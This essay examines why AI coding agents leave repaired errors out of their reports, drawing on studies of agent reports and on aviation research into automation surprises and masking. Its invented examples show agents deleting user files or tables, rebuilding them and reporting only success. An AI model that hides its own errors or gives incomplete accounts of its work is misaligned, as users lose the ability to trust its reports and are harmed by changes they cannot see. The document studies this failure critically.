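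An agent may also leave out a repair for lack of space. In Xu and colleagues' tasks, the full record averaged about 167,000 characters and the accumulated reports about 6,600. An agent has to omit nearly everything, and a finished repair can seem less urgent than an open question. Xu and colleagues partly tested this explanation using reports of about the same length, rewritten with the full record at hand. These raised readers' scores by about eight points, so some of the missing information would have fitted into the space the agents used.

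An agent may also have lost track of the error by the time it reports, because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*. This could happen in the web shop once a summary replaced the early part of the session.

The evidence suggests this is not the usual reason. Xu and colleagues' agents could answer nearly all the questions when asked directly, so they still had most of the information missing from their reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the number of turns in a session didn't predict omission once they accounted for the numbers of actions and claims. Neither study separately examined sessions in which a summary had removed an error, though, so the explanation could still hold for very long sessions.

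Training may also contribute. Developers train agents partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If the score depends only on whether the final tests pass, a run in which the agent silently repairs its error scores the same as one in which it admits the error, so the agent has no incentive to mention it. If a judge also reads the report and prefers confident accounts, admitting the error could lower the score.

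Yang and colleagues take a version of this idea from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* and treat it as a hypothesis that still needs testing. They point to a related case in which a model called Qwen-AgentWorld, trained to predict the results of an agent's actions, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. The assurances raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. This shows that training can encourage reassuring text when a judge rewards it, but it is weaker evidence about coding agents, because Qwen-AgentWorld was simulating an environment and had no work of its own to report.

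Public tests of agents rarely reward disclosure either. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) compared twelve earlier benchmarks and judged that only one scored, even partly, whether the agent tells the user about an error. Task-completion scores can miss even an unrepaired error. In one group of their experiments, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. Developers may not train on benchmarks, but benchmarks influence what they try to improve.

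Penalising only false claims could make silent repairs more common. Yang and colleagues warn that such a penalty encourages agents to leave things out, because an agent that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The web shop's agent would get full marks for both the task and honesty, even though it didn't report its repair.

### Why there is no rate for silent repairs

None of the three studies of reports counted silent repairs. Xu and colleagues measured which questions readers could answer, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted actions, and Yang and colleagues counted unfaithful claims.

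Multiplying the 71% of successful runs that contain a corrected error by the 91% of actions that reports omit doesn't give a reliable share of successful runs with a silent repair. The result, about 64%, assumes that reports omit repairs as often as they omit individual actions, but a single repair usually takes several actions. Suppose a repair takes five steps and each has a 9.4% chance of appearing in the report. If the agent reports either all five or none, it mentions the repair 9.4% of the time. If each step's chance is independent of the others, it mentions at least one of them 39% of the time. The data don't favour either assumption, and a report that mentions one of the steps may still not mention the error.

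The 91% also averages over every action in a session, including routine ones such as opening a file. Agents may mention repairs more often than routine actions because repairs are unusual, or less often because a repaired error no longer affects the result. Finally, the 71% comes from 2025 models working in test environments without a user, while the 91% comes from developers' own projects. The 71% includes errors that changed nothing, and the 91% includes work in which the agent made no error.

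Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, covers related behaviour in its sections on misleading users and on uncritically reporting flawed results. Its executive summary mentions a surprising number of cases in which the model stated an answer confidently although it was unsure, but gives no figure for how often the model disclosed mistakes it had corrected. A model that never overstates its confidence could still leave a repair out of its report.

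*SecondChance* comes closer than the other studies to counting unreported repairs, because it scores correction and disclosure separately. Ten models first attempted a range of tasks, and the researchers selected 129 points at which one of them had just made an error. They restored the files or accounts to their state at each point and had 12 models continue from there. Depending on the run, the model received no help, a notice that an error had occurred, the error's location or a full repair plan. In one set of tasks, the agent served a simulated customer of a phone company or a bank. A run in these tasks counted as a complete recovery only if the agent corrected the error, finished the task and told the customer about the error, before or after correcting it.

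Even the best model recovered completely in only 16% of runs without help and 27% with a repair plan, across the environments it was tested in. These figures don't give a rate of silent repairs, because a run could also fail for breaking a company policy, making a false claim or never correcting the error. Dokme and colleagues selected the errors to compare models, so their sample doesn't reflect how often agents make errors in ordinary work.

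Most of the runs began with an error that a different model had made. The agent found it in the history it was given and had to decide whether to tell the customer. An agent that has just overwritten a file itself might be more or less likely to mention the mistake.

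## What aviation research found about automation that changes state by itself

If an agent's report leaves out a repair, the user can learn of it only by noticing a change in the system. The studies of agents' reports did not test whether users notice such changes. The nearest evidence comes from airline cockpits, where the automation changes its own settings many times in a flight. Researchers have asked pilots what surprised them about this automation and used simulators to observe what they missed.

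### Modes, and a change that nobody commanded

Airline pilots do little of their flying by hand. They enter the height, speed and route they want into a *flight management system*, a group of linked computers that works the controls for them. The system can reach a target in several ways, called *modes*. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report to NASA that collects three of their studies, count at least five modes for changing altitude. One holds the rate of climb that a pilot has dialled in, and another follows a complete flight path that the pilots typed in earlier.

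Pilots select modes with buttons on a panel, and a *mode display* on the main instrument screen shows short codes for the active ones. The same numerical settings can make the aircraft fly differently in different modes, so pilots need to know the mode to predict what the aircraft will do.

The automation can also change modes without an immediately preceding command, which is called an *indirect mode change*. For example, when the aircraft reaches its target altitude, the system switches from climbing to holding that altitude. It also switches out of a mode that would take the aircraft outside safe limits.

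Suppose an aircraft is climbing to 30,000 feet in Vertical Speed mode, and the pilot has set a climb rate of 2,500 feet a minute. The system raises or lowers the nose to hold that rate, while engine power maintains the speed. The engines produce less power as the air gets thinner, and at 27,000 feet they can no longer sustain both the climb rate and the speed, so the aircraft slows down. When the speed falls out of its permitted range, the system switches to Level Change mode, which controls speed with the nose instead, and the code on the mode display changes. The nose drops, the speed recovers, and the aircraft climbs at whatever rate the engines can sustain, say 900 feet a minute.

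The change protects the aircraft, but the pilot still believes it is climbing at the original rate. She expects to cover the remaining 3,000 feet in a little over a minute, and it will now take more than three. Like the web shop's developer, she has little reason to question a number she set herself.

### From mode errors to automation surprises

The idea of a *mode error* comes from research on simpler devices such as word processors. A user makes a mode error when they think the program is in one mode and give a command that means something else in its actual mode. These devices change mode only when the user does something, so the user has to act to go wrong. Sarter and Woods argued that the idea was too narrow for aircraft, where a pilot can also go wrong by doing nothing while the mode changes.

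They therefore wrote about *mode awareness*, the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. In the climb above, a pilot with full mode awareness would know that the system was holding the rate of climb and would stop doing so if the speed fell too far. Without that knowledge, she may learn of the change through an *automation surprise*, when the aircraft does something she doesn't expect.

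Sarter and Woods use a 1990 crash at Bangalore to show how easily a pilot can enter a mode unknowingly. An Airbus A320 was descending to the runway when it went into a mode called Open Descent. In this mode, the engines idle, and the system maintains speed by lowering the nose. It also ignores any altitude limits the pilots entered earlier. One of at least three ways to enter the mode is to select a lower altitude while the aircraft is within 200 feet of the altitude selected before, because the system is then already levelling off. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't realise how close he was to the earlier altitude, and so didn't expect his selection to change the mode. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

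Here the pilot gave a command just before the change, so the change wasn't strictly indirect. But the command had an effect he hadn't asked for, and the web shop's trouble began the same way.

### What pilots reported

In 1986 and 1987, Earl Wiener surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757. According to Sarter and Woods's summary of the results, about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that they didn't understand some of its modes and features. These ratings recorded how pilots felt about the automation, but not which events had surprised them.

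Sarter and Woods therefore asked pilots of another aircraft, the Boeing 737-300, to describe particular surprises. They sent their questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and the 135 who replied averaged about 940 hours on the aircraft. In 28 reports, pilots described a mode change that nobody had commanded, most often the switch from Vertical Speed to Level Change. The largest category concerned the modes that follow a planned path up or down, and 38 of its reports were about the system's calculations, which many pilots couldn't visualise. Another 54 reports arose because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and a format that one version accepted could fail in another.

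Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to describe may have been more likely to reply. The survey therefore shows what kinds of surprise occur, but not how many pilots experience them or how often.

Sarter also watched ten crews in fifteen simulator sessions as they trained for the 737-300. The crews learned the basic operations within about three sessions, but in the later sessions they still had trouble keeping track of mode changes they hadn't commanded. For instance, after the aircraft levels off, the system switches by itself to holding the altitude. A pilot who then wants to climb has to select a climb mode again, because entering a new altitude isn't enough.

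### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested twenty airline pilots on these problems. Each pilot flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated aircraft, and the other six were finishing their training for the 737-300. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control. Some of the problems occurred during the flight, and the researchers asked the pilots about others in its quieter moments.

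Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse when they had to predict or override the automation.

| Question or task | Pilots who got it right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle when abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Name the two main mode codes that appear during takeoff | 5 |
| Give the height at which the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | 5 |
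| Name all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode | 3 |
| Explain what happens if the rate of climb in Vertical Speed mode is too high | 9 |

The last row is the transition from the climb described above. Eleven of the twenty pilots couldn't say what the aircraft would do, including all six who were finishing their training.

The takeoff question shows how such a gap could lead to a wrong action. During takeoff, an automatic throttle pushes the thrust levers forward. If a pilot pulls them back below 64 knots without disconnecting the automatic throttle, it will push them forward again. Sixteen pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse the engines and brake, but didn't mention the automatic throttle. Three of them noticed the omission when the researchers asked about it. Of the four who answered correctly, one did so only because he thought the action was standard procedure.

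In another test, the researchers cut off the *glideslope*, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway. The main instrument screen indicates this failure by removing the markers that depend on the beam. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that screen. Sarter and Woods didn't time the pilots precisely, but concluded that making something disappear is a poor way to signal a fault. In the web shop, the note explaining the figure of 120 had also disappeared from the file.

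Some pilots were surprised by the gaps in their own knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots stay unaware of these gaps because they stick to a few familiar modes, and because the situations that would expose the gaps are rare. If so, surveys like Wiener's understate the problem, since pilots can't report gaps they have never noticed.

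Sarter and Woods chose the tasks because earlier pilots had struggled with them, and several questions tested knowledge of events that a pilot might not meet for years. The scores therefore don't measure performance in ordinary flying. The experiment shows that experienced pilots can operate the automation well day to day and still be unable to predict what it will do when something unusual happens.

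### The three conditions and how crews find out

These pilots all flew one type of Boeing. Sarter and Woods went on to collect surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation has more authority over the flight. In their 1998 report, Woods and Sarter drew on this whole series of studies to say when surprises are most likely. Three conditions have to come together:

1. The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
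2. The users' mental models have gaps about how the automation behaves in different situations.
3. The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

The conditions reinforce one another. Sarter and Woods had already observed that weak feedback also keeps pilots from correcting their mental models, because they can't learn from a change they didn't see. A pilot who doesn't know a mode can change by itself has no reason to look at the mode display at the right moment. One complaint in Woods and Sarter's report is that "unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

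Woods and Sarter also found that crews usually discover the mismatch when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have started down, and seldom from displays of the automation's state. One report in the 737-300 survey follows this pattern. Air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew didn't correct the figure in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level. By the time they had worked out why and started down, the speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The system then flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, and the speed rose to the aircraft's maximum limit.

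However, a collection of reported surprises is bound to make displays look worse than they are, because a pilot who sees a mode change on the display and corrects it has no surprise to report. Woods and Sarter also note that most such breakdowns in airline service have no significant consequences.

An eye-tracking study (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) is better evidence on this point, because the researchers recorded where every pilot looked, whether or not anything surprised the pilot. Mumaw described the set-up in *What's it doing now?* (2000), when the analysis had just begun. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots, half of them captains, flew a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers altered the mode display at several points to see whether the pilots noticed. The pilots looked at basic instruments, such as those for speed and altitude, far more than at the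 mode display.

*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, describes a test of twenty pilots. Toward the end of the cruise, the aircraft should be in a mode called VNAV PTH, which starts the descent at the planned point. The researchers had put it in VNAV ALT, which would keep it at its cruising height. Four pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Nine of the other sixteen looked at the VNAV ALT code and did nothing. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend said they were surprised and didn't understand what had happened.

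Making the display more noticeable might not have helped those nine pilots, because they had already looked at it. They may not have registered which of two similar codes was showing, or they may have read the code correctly without knowing what it meant for the descent. Mumaw and Billman can't tell which happened from the eye movements alone. They add that a pilot can look at an instrument while thinking about a radio message or her next vacation.

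### What a missed mode change proves

Researchers can't observe mode awareness directly, so they infer it from what people do. Plum and Shi (2025), writing about drivers of partly automated cars in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, argue that this inference is weak. A driver who texts when she should be watching the road may believe the car is in a mode that allows it, or she may know which mode it is in and text anyway. A confused driver may also do the right thing by luck, or because the design of the controls nudges her toward it. Plum and Shi also point out that studies define mode awareness differently, and they know of no standard way to measure it. They recommend combining several measures.

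The cockpit studies did this to some extent. Sarter and Woods both watched and questioned their pilots, and the eye-tracking study added a test of what the pilots knew about the modes. But questions can also distort the result. Sarter and Woods warn that asking a pilot about a piece of information tells her that it matters. The three pilots who remembered the automatic throttle only when asked might have forgotten it on a real runway.

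Explanations based on mode awareness can also be circular. If a researcher infers from a missed change that a pilot lacked mode awareness, that lack can't explain why she missed the change. Sarter and Woods come close to conceding this when they call the broader term *situation awareness* "just a label" for several mental activities, including the control of attention. They want researchers to study those activities instead of looking for a better definition.

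The criticism matters most when choosing a remedy, because a pilot who never looked at the display needs different help from one who looked and misunderstood. It matters less for the comparison with silent repairs, which depends only on what the researchers observed. The automation was in a different state from the one the pilots expected, and most of the pilots didn't correct it.

### How far the findings carry over to AI agents

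AI agents meet the first condition more fully than cockpit automation does. After the user's request, an agent usually bases each action on the result of the previous one. In the web shop, the agent did everything in response to a single request.

But cockpit modes change by rules that engineers wrote in advance. Two aircraft with the same software will leave Vertical Speed mode under the same conditions, so pilots can learn the rule. An agent improvises its repair and may repair the same error differently the next time, so the user can't learn a rule for when to check.

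A silent repair also tends to change stored data, while a mode change alters how the system pursues its targets. One event in Mumaw's flight was closer to a silent repair. When the runway changed, the system deleted the takeoff speeds, and an altitude restriction on the route reverted from exactly 9,000 feet to 9,000 feet or above. Similarly, the agent's default of 30 seconds replaced the developer's 120. But a pilot who has just entered a new runway has a reason to check the rest of the route, whereas the developer had asked only for a mail server and had no such reason to check the payment settings.

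The second condition, gaps in the user's mental model, covers two kinds of knowledge. Drawing on earlier research, Plum and Shi distinguish knowing how a system's modes work in general from knowing which one is active now. Pilots work with a finite set of modes described in long manuals, so training can at least address the general knowledge. A developer can also learn that agents sometimes rebuild lost files from memory, which might persuade her to keep copies. But she would need some record of the event to know that it happened in Tuesday's session.

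Feedback is weaker for the agent's user in most respects. A pilot has a display that always shows the active modes, while the developer gets one message at the end of the task. She could open the execution log, but that may not be enough, since nine professional pilots in the eye-tracking study looked at the wrong code on a small display they knew well and didn't act on it. A log entry showing that the agent wrote the whole configuration file would alert the developer only if she considered that adding a mail server takes one line.

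She also can't find out the way most crews do. If an aircraft should be descending and isn't, the altimeter soon shows it, but a shop with a waiting time of 30 seconds works exactly like one with a waiting time of 120 seconds until the payment provider is slow.

Pilots also have a duty to monitor the automation, and usually a colleague who shares that duty, although Mumaw noted in 2000 that they had no clear guidance on how to monitor these cockpits. People often give a task to an agent so that they don't have to watch it. These differences suggest that users would miss more changes than pilots do.

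The main reason for caution about that conclusion is that users of agents may have more time than pilots. Sarter and Woods found that pilots had most trouble in unusual situations that demanded a quick response, often while they were doing other tasks. The developer could spend an hour comparing her settings with an old note if she knew there was something to compare. Users might therefore do better than pilots once something prompts them to look, so the failure rates from the simulators can't be treated as a minimum for users.

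*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, suggests how much people can work out away from the controls. Airline pilots read descriptions of surprises and tried to explain the causes. In one scenario, an aircraft is climbing and about to capture its target altitude when the pilot selects a lower one. The aircraft keeps climbing because the system has already entered its capture mode and no longer responds to the new altitude. Of the 89 pilots who received this scenario, 49.4% gave only acceptable explanations and 41.6% gave no acceptable ones.

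Pilots did much worse when more of the automation's workings were hidden. In the easiest scenario, the aircraft turned too late and overshot its approach course, which could also have happened with a pilot flying by hand, and 83.1% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. In the hardest, the aircraft missed altitude restrictions because of calculations that the pilots couldn't see, and only 21.3% did so. Pilots with more flying experience did no better overall.

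So even when pilots knew the automation had surprised someone and had an accurate description of what it had done, many couldn't find the cause. The web shop's developer wouldn't have that description.

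## Automation that compensates for trouble without saying so

The closest parallel in cockpit automation to a silent repair is *masking*, in which the automation continuously compensates for a growing problem and so hides its signs from the crew. When an autopilot changes mode, a new code appears on the pilots' display. But if it corrects for a fault in the aircraft without changing mode, the mode display stays the same while the corrections grow.

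A lane-keeping system, which steers for the driver, can mask a slowly leaking tyre. Suppose the right front tyre starts to lose air. The car pulls to the right, so the system steers slightly left. As the tyre gets softer, the system steers further left, but the car stays in the middle of its lane and the driver sees nothing wrong. Eventually the system reaches the largest steering angle its designers allow. The car drifts right, the system switches itself off, and the driver has to take over a car that pulls hard to one side. If he had been steering, he would have felt the pull much earlier.

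### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles met light turbulence at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot was engaged. When the plane's speed began to vary, an automatic system reduced the power of all four engines and then increased it again. Three engines responded, but the outermost engine on the right wing stayed near idle and later stopped producing power.

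An aircraft with more thrust on the left than on the right turns and rolls to the right. Boeing trained pilots to counter this mainly with the rudder, the movable surface on the tail fin. The 747's autopilot couldn't move the rudder. It could only use surfaces on the wings to hold the right wing up, and as it did so, the pilots' control wheels turned to the left. It could turn them at most 22.9°.

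The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the next few minutes from the aircraft's data recorder. These figures come from the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986):

| Time | Control wheel | Bank | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | Centred | Level | All four engines are at low power |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | The right outer engine has failed to speed up |
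| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left | The engine has stopped producing power |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | 3° left | The autopilot reaches its limit |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | Level | The aircraft is rolling to the right |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right | The captain has just released the altitude hold |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right | The captain disconnects the autopilot |

For two and a half minutes, the wheel moved further left while the aircraft held its altitude and its heading changed by only about 4°. When the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft was banking slightly left, so the roll to the right first brought the wings level. For a few seconds the reading on the bank indicator seemed to improve, although the autopilot could no longer stop the roll.

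The captain was watching the speed, which had been falling since the engine stopped. He released the altitude hold to lower the nose, then disconnected the autopilot to lower it faster. Within seconds the wheel moved back to the centre and then as far as 59° to the right, in the direction of the roll. The aircraft lost more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds and rolled all the way over. Inside the cloud, the pilots saw their attitude indicators spin, and the first officer concluded that the instruments had failed. The NTSB found nothing to support this and thought the crew had most likely become disoriented. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud. Large parts of the tail had broken off, and two people were seriously injured.

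The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". Apart from the falling speed, the turning wheel was the only sign in the cockpit that the situation was getting worse. Pilots don't routinely look at the wheel, and the captain couldn't feel it move because he wasn't holding it.

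Masking explains only part of this accident. The crew knew the engine had failed because the flight engineer had told the captain. Once the autopilot had reached its limit, it masked very little. For more than 50 seconds before the captain disconnected it, the instrument beside his speed indicator showed a growing bank to the right. The NTSB concluded that he missed this because he was distracted. The same engine had also lost power on two flights in the previous four days, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude and continued.

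### Comair 3272

The second accident left the crew much less time. On 9 January 1997, a Comair Embraer 120, a small twin-propeller airliner, was descending through cloud towards Detroit with 29 people on board. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), a thin, rough layer of ice built up on its wings, possibly too thin for the pilots to see.

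Ice reduces lift and adds drag. Investigators estimated the extra drag by adding it to a simulation until the simulated aircraft flew like the real one. They didn't need to add any for the part of the flight at 8,000 feet. For the part at 4,500 feet, less than six minutes later, they had to add about three quarters of the drag that lowering the landing gear would cause, although part of this came from the higher angle at which the wings were meeting the air. The pilots were descending and slowing down as air traffic control had instructed, and a crew that is trying to slow down has little reason to notice extra drag.

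To match the aircraft's roll, investigators also had to assume that the left wing had lost about twice as much lift as the right. This imbalance made the aircraft tend to roll left. A controller then asked for a left turn, and the autopilot started it at 15:54:05. In this mode it would normally bank the aircraft by about 25°. At 15:54:10 the bank had reached 23° and the autopilot began turning the wheel to the right to stop the roll, but the bank kept increasing. It passed 30° at 15:54:16, as the pilots began adding power. At 15:54:24 it passed 45°, where the autopilot disconnects automatically.

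At that moment the wheel was about 18° to the right. Less than two seconds later it was about 19° to the left, and the bank had increased from 45° to 140°, well past the point where the wings are vertical. The aircraft hit the ground shortly afterwards, killing everyone on board.

The autopilot had been holding the wheel with a force of about 43 pounds, and when it disconnected, the air flowing over the wings pushed the control surfaces the other way. Investigators calculated that the swing of the wheel could account for a roll of up to 49° per second, the uneven lift for 12° and the added engine power for 5°. The total of up to 66° per second is close to the 67° on the recorder. Most of the roll rate therefore probably came from the sudden loss and reversal of the autopilot's correction, and much less of it directly from the ice.

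Until the autopilot disconnected, the cockpit had no warning for a bank steeper than the autopilot would command. A separate warning computer announced excessive bank, but only above 50°. Its manufacturer had first chosen 40°, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked for 50° because it expected too many false alarms during training at the lower limit. The manufacturer told investigators that it would be fairly simple to add a warning limit of 30° or 35° for when the autopilot was engaged.

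A few seconds' notice might have been enough. In simulator tests with the same ice effects, a pilot added power three seconds earlier than the Comair crew had, at a slightly higher speed. The autopilot then held the bank within its normal limit and stayed engaged. The crew did get some warning of the low speed, since the captain remarked on the low-speed indicator about three seconds before the autopilot disconnected.

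The NTSB blamed this accident mainly on the FAA, for setting inadequate standards for flight in icing conditions, allowing inadequate minimum speeds and not making airlines adopt a de-icing procedure. It also listed as contributing factors the crew's decision to fly so slowly in those conditions with the flaps retracted, and Comair's unclear guidance on speed. The statement of probable cause doesn't mention the autopilot, but a later FAA summary, *Embraer EMB-120RT*, places the loss of control after the autopilot's automatic disconnection.

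The investigators themselves cited masking to explain part of the China Airlines accident. For Comair, masking is an interpretation of the recorded sequence, and it fits less fully because the autopilot countered the roll for only about 14 seconds and the bank was visibly growing for most of that time.

### Too much automation or too little feedback

In 1990, the psychologist Donald Norman argued that the fault in such incidents lies in poor feedback, not in too much automation. He compared an autopilot with a human colleague, who would have remarked on the trouble. People who read reports of these incidents tend instead to blame either the pilots for trusting the automation or the automation for doing too much of the flying.

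Suppose the first officer, rather than the autopilot, had been flying flight 006. By 10:12:30 he would have been holding the wheel 7° to the left to fly straight, and 40 seconds later 20°. At some point he would surely have said that he needed more and more left wheel. The captain would have delegated just as much of the flying, and his own hands would still have been off the controls. The only difference would have been the first officer's remark, so delegation alone can't explain why the captain didn't know.

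The NTSB instead concluded that the captain should have disconnected the autopilot when the engine first failed to respond, as his training recommended, because he would then have had to make the growing correction himself. That would also have given him the missing cue. But this works only if the pilot already suspects that he should take over, and the NTSB's report cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. The report makes no recommendations, so it proposes no change to what the autopilot shows the crew.

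Norman's comparison depends on the colleague being the one who steers, since that person would have noticed the trouble. Flight 006 had a first officer, who told the captain that the speed was falling and later that the aircraft was banking right. The captain said he had already disconnected the autopilot by the time of the second remark, when the bank was more than 60°. The first officer had been busy with the radio and wasn't holding the wheel, so, like the captain, he couldn't feel the autopilot compensating. A colleague who only watches the automation may miss the same things as the captain.

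More feedback also has a drawback, as the dispute over the bank warning shows. A good first officer doesn't report every small correction, because he can judge which ones matter. An alarm with a fixed threshold can't make that judgement, and pilots who hear it too often may stop responding. Norman identifies the fault, but designers still have to decide which corrections the system should report.

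Woods and Sarter cite Norman's paper to support a broader argument against both "human error" and "over-automation" as explanations, because each treats the person and the machine as separate parts, one of which must have broken. They describe a class of "going sour" accidents, in which the crew and the automation together turn a minor, recoverable event into a serious one through a series of small misjudgements. Flight 006 fits this description well, because an engine failure at cruising altitude isn't an emergency and the crew had more than three minutes to deal with it.

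Woods and Sarter also observe that coping with a problem takes more work as the problem grows, so automation that is awkward to supervise demands the most attention when people have the least to spare. As the autopilot approached its limit, the captain was dealing with an engine restart, a falling speed and a request for a lower altitude. Woods and Sarter warn that reviewers who know how an accident ended can easily ask how anyone could have missed the crucial sign. The NTSB's criticism of the captain is open to that objection. Woods and Sarter's own account is hard to test, because a reviewer can describe almost any accident involving a person and a machine as a failure of coordination.

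Dekker and Woods returned to the subject more than thirty years after Norman did. Their paper, *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), is about automated systems that misbehave while they have high autonomy and high authority. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, reads it as a call for designers to at least make sure that strong automation isn't silent, since they can't rule out every way it might be wrong. Barshi, who studies pilots and air traffic controllers at NASA, adds that silence leaves people unable to tell when they should step in.

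The two autopilots were strong and silent, but "wrong" fits them less well, because both corrected in the right direction and the Comair autopilot disconnected where its designers meant it to. All three words apply to the web shop's agent. It destroyed a file by mistake, had the authority to write a new one, and mentioned neither the mistake nor the new file in its report.

### How far a silent repair resembles masking

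Masking and silent repair both keep a result looking normal and leave evidence where people seldom look. The 747's control wheel was in front of the captain throughout, just as the agent's execution log was on the developer's computer.

The two cases end differently. An autopilot has to keep correcting because the dead engine or the ice is still there. If the problem keeps growing, the autopilot eventually reaches its limit and the crew finds out, however late. The agent finished its repair in a few minutes, and no continuing correction to the web shop's settings was left that could reach a limit and reveal the problem. The 30-second waiting time it left behind stayed as it was until a slow afternoon at the payment provider.

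The developer is better off than the Comair crew in that her problem doesn't grow while she is unaware of it, and she has hours rather than seconds to work on it when it surfaces. But she is worse off in that a failed payment gives her no sign that an agent once rewrote her configuration file, whereas chimes and a spoken warning alerted the pilots when the autopilot disconnected.

An agent that runs continuously could produce masking in the full sense. Suppose a company has an agent keep a server running, and a faulty program on the server fills the disk with temporary files. Each night the agent deletes old files to make room, and each night it has to delete more. The server works normally, and the agent reports every morning that all is well. One night there are no old files left to delete, and the server stops. The engineers find a full disk and a fault that is weeks old, and they may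 not know the agent had been deleting anything.

In each case, the correction removes the cue that would have led someone to look for the problem. Without the autopilot's correction, the 747 would have started rolling to the right soon after the engine failed to respond, while it still had plenty of speed and the captain had time to use the rudder. If the web shop's agent had left the configuration file broken, the developer would have seen an error page and checked every line.

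The same reasoning suggests that users should worry most about repairs that pass every check but still leave something changed. A poor repair fails a test, so the user hears about it, and a perfect one leaves nothing wrong in the system, though the user may still be mistaken about its history. As agents get better at repairing their errors, they should leave fewer changes behind, but the remaining ones will tend to be those that no test or error message reveals.

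## How a false belief about the system turns into a human error

A change that no test reveals can stay in a system for months without hurting anyone. It does harm once somebody relies on the part that changed, and this can happen even to a careful worker, as a second invented example shows.

### From a deleted table to six wrong refunds

A company sells garden furniture online. One Tuesday morning, its website charges six customers 15 dollars too much for delivery. At noon the sales manager exports the list of orders to a spreadsheet, marks the six overcharged orders and leaves the refunds for the next day. The newest order is number 5,240.

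At 12:30 he asks an agent to add a column for gift messages to the orders table. The agent decides to build a new table with the extra column and copy the orders into it, but it deletes the old table first. The copy fails, so the agent restores a snapshot from 6:00 that morning, which ends at order 5,200. The 40 orders placed since then are missing, so the agent re-creates them from the payment provider's records, which list each customer's name, address and purchases.

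The shop had numbered its orders as they arrived, but the provider lists the newest payment first. The agent inserts the orders in the provider's sequence, and the database gives each one the next free number. Order *n* is now order 10,441 − *n*, so all 40 numbers have changed. Ana's order was 5,203 and is now 5,238, while Ben's order is now 5,203.

The agent counts the rows and finds 5,240, the same as before. It correctly reports that the new column is in place and that the table holds 5,240 orders.

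On Wednesday the manager copies the six order numbers from his spreadsheet into a refund form and enters 15 dollars for each. The form refunds whoever made the payment attached to each number. Six customers who were owed nothing, including Ben, each receive 15 dollars, while Ana and the five others who were owed refunds receive nothing.

| Event | What is true | What the manager believes | Missing cue |
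|---|---|---|---|
| He exports the list | 5,203 is Ana's order | 5,203 is Ana's order | None, because he is right |
| The agent deletes the table | The shop has no orders table | The agent is adding a column | An alert about the deletion |
| The agent restores the snapshot | The last 40 orders exist only as payments | The table holds all 5,240 orders | A notice that the table dates from 6:00 |
| The agent re-creates 40 orders | 5,203 is Ben's order | 5,203 is Ana's order | A comparison of numbers with customers |
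| The agent reports | The last 40 orders have new numbers | Only the column is new | A sentence about the deletion and the repair |
| He issues the refunds | The money goes to Ben | The money goes to Ana | The customer's name on the refund form |

The row count couldn't have revealed the problem, because rearranging the orders doesn't change it. The total value of the orders and an alphabetical list of customers would also match. Only a check that pairs each number with its customer would fail. If the agent copied the payment times, the problem is visible in the table's last 40 rows, where the times run backwards, but the manager has no reason to scroll through them.

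The 40 orders make up less than 1% of the 5,240 in the table. If the manager had refunded six orders at random, the chance of including even one of the 40 would have been about 4.5%. He refunded six of them because the agent had disturbed the newest orders, which are the ones people are still working on.

### The right action for the wrong state

Donald Norman divided human errors into slips and mistakes. In a slip, a person means to do one thing and does another, such as typing 5,230 instead of 5,203. In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do, but the intention was wrong. The manager's error was a mistake, because he meant to refund order 5,203 and did so.

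The psychologist James Reason drew much the same line in his book *Human Error* (1990), by asking whether the plan failed or only its execution. He then divided mistakes into those people make when they have no ready rule for a situation and have to reason from an incomplete picture, and those they make when they apply a good rule in a situation it doesn't fit. The manager's rule was to repay a customer by refunding their order number, which works as long as orders keep their numbers and had presumably worked every time before.

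If the manager had entered the same six numbers in the database as it stood at noon on Tuesday, all six customers would have got their money. His action was correct for the state he believed the database was in, and it failed only because that belief was false.

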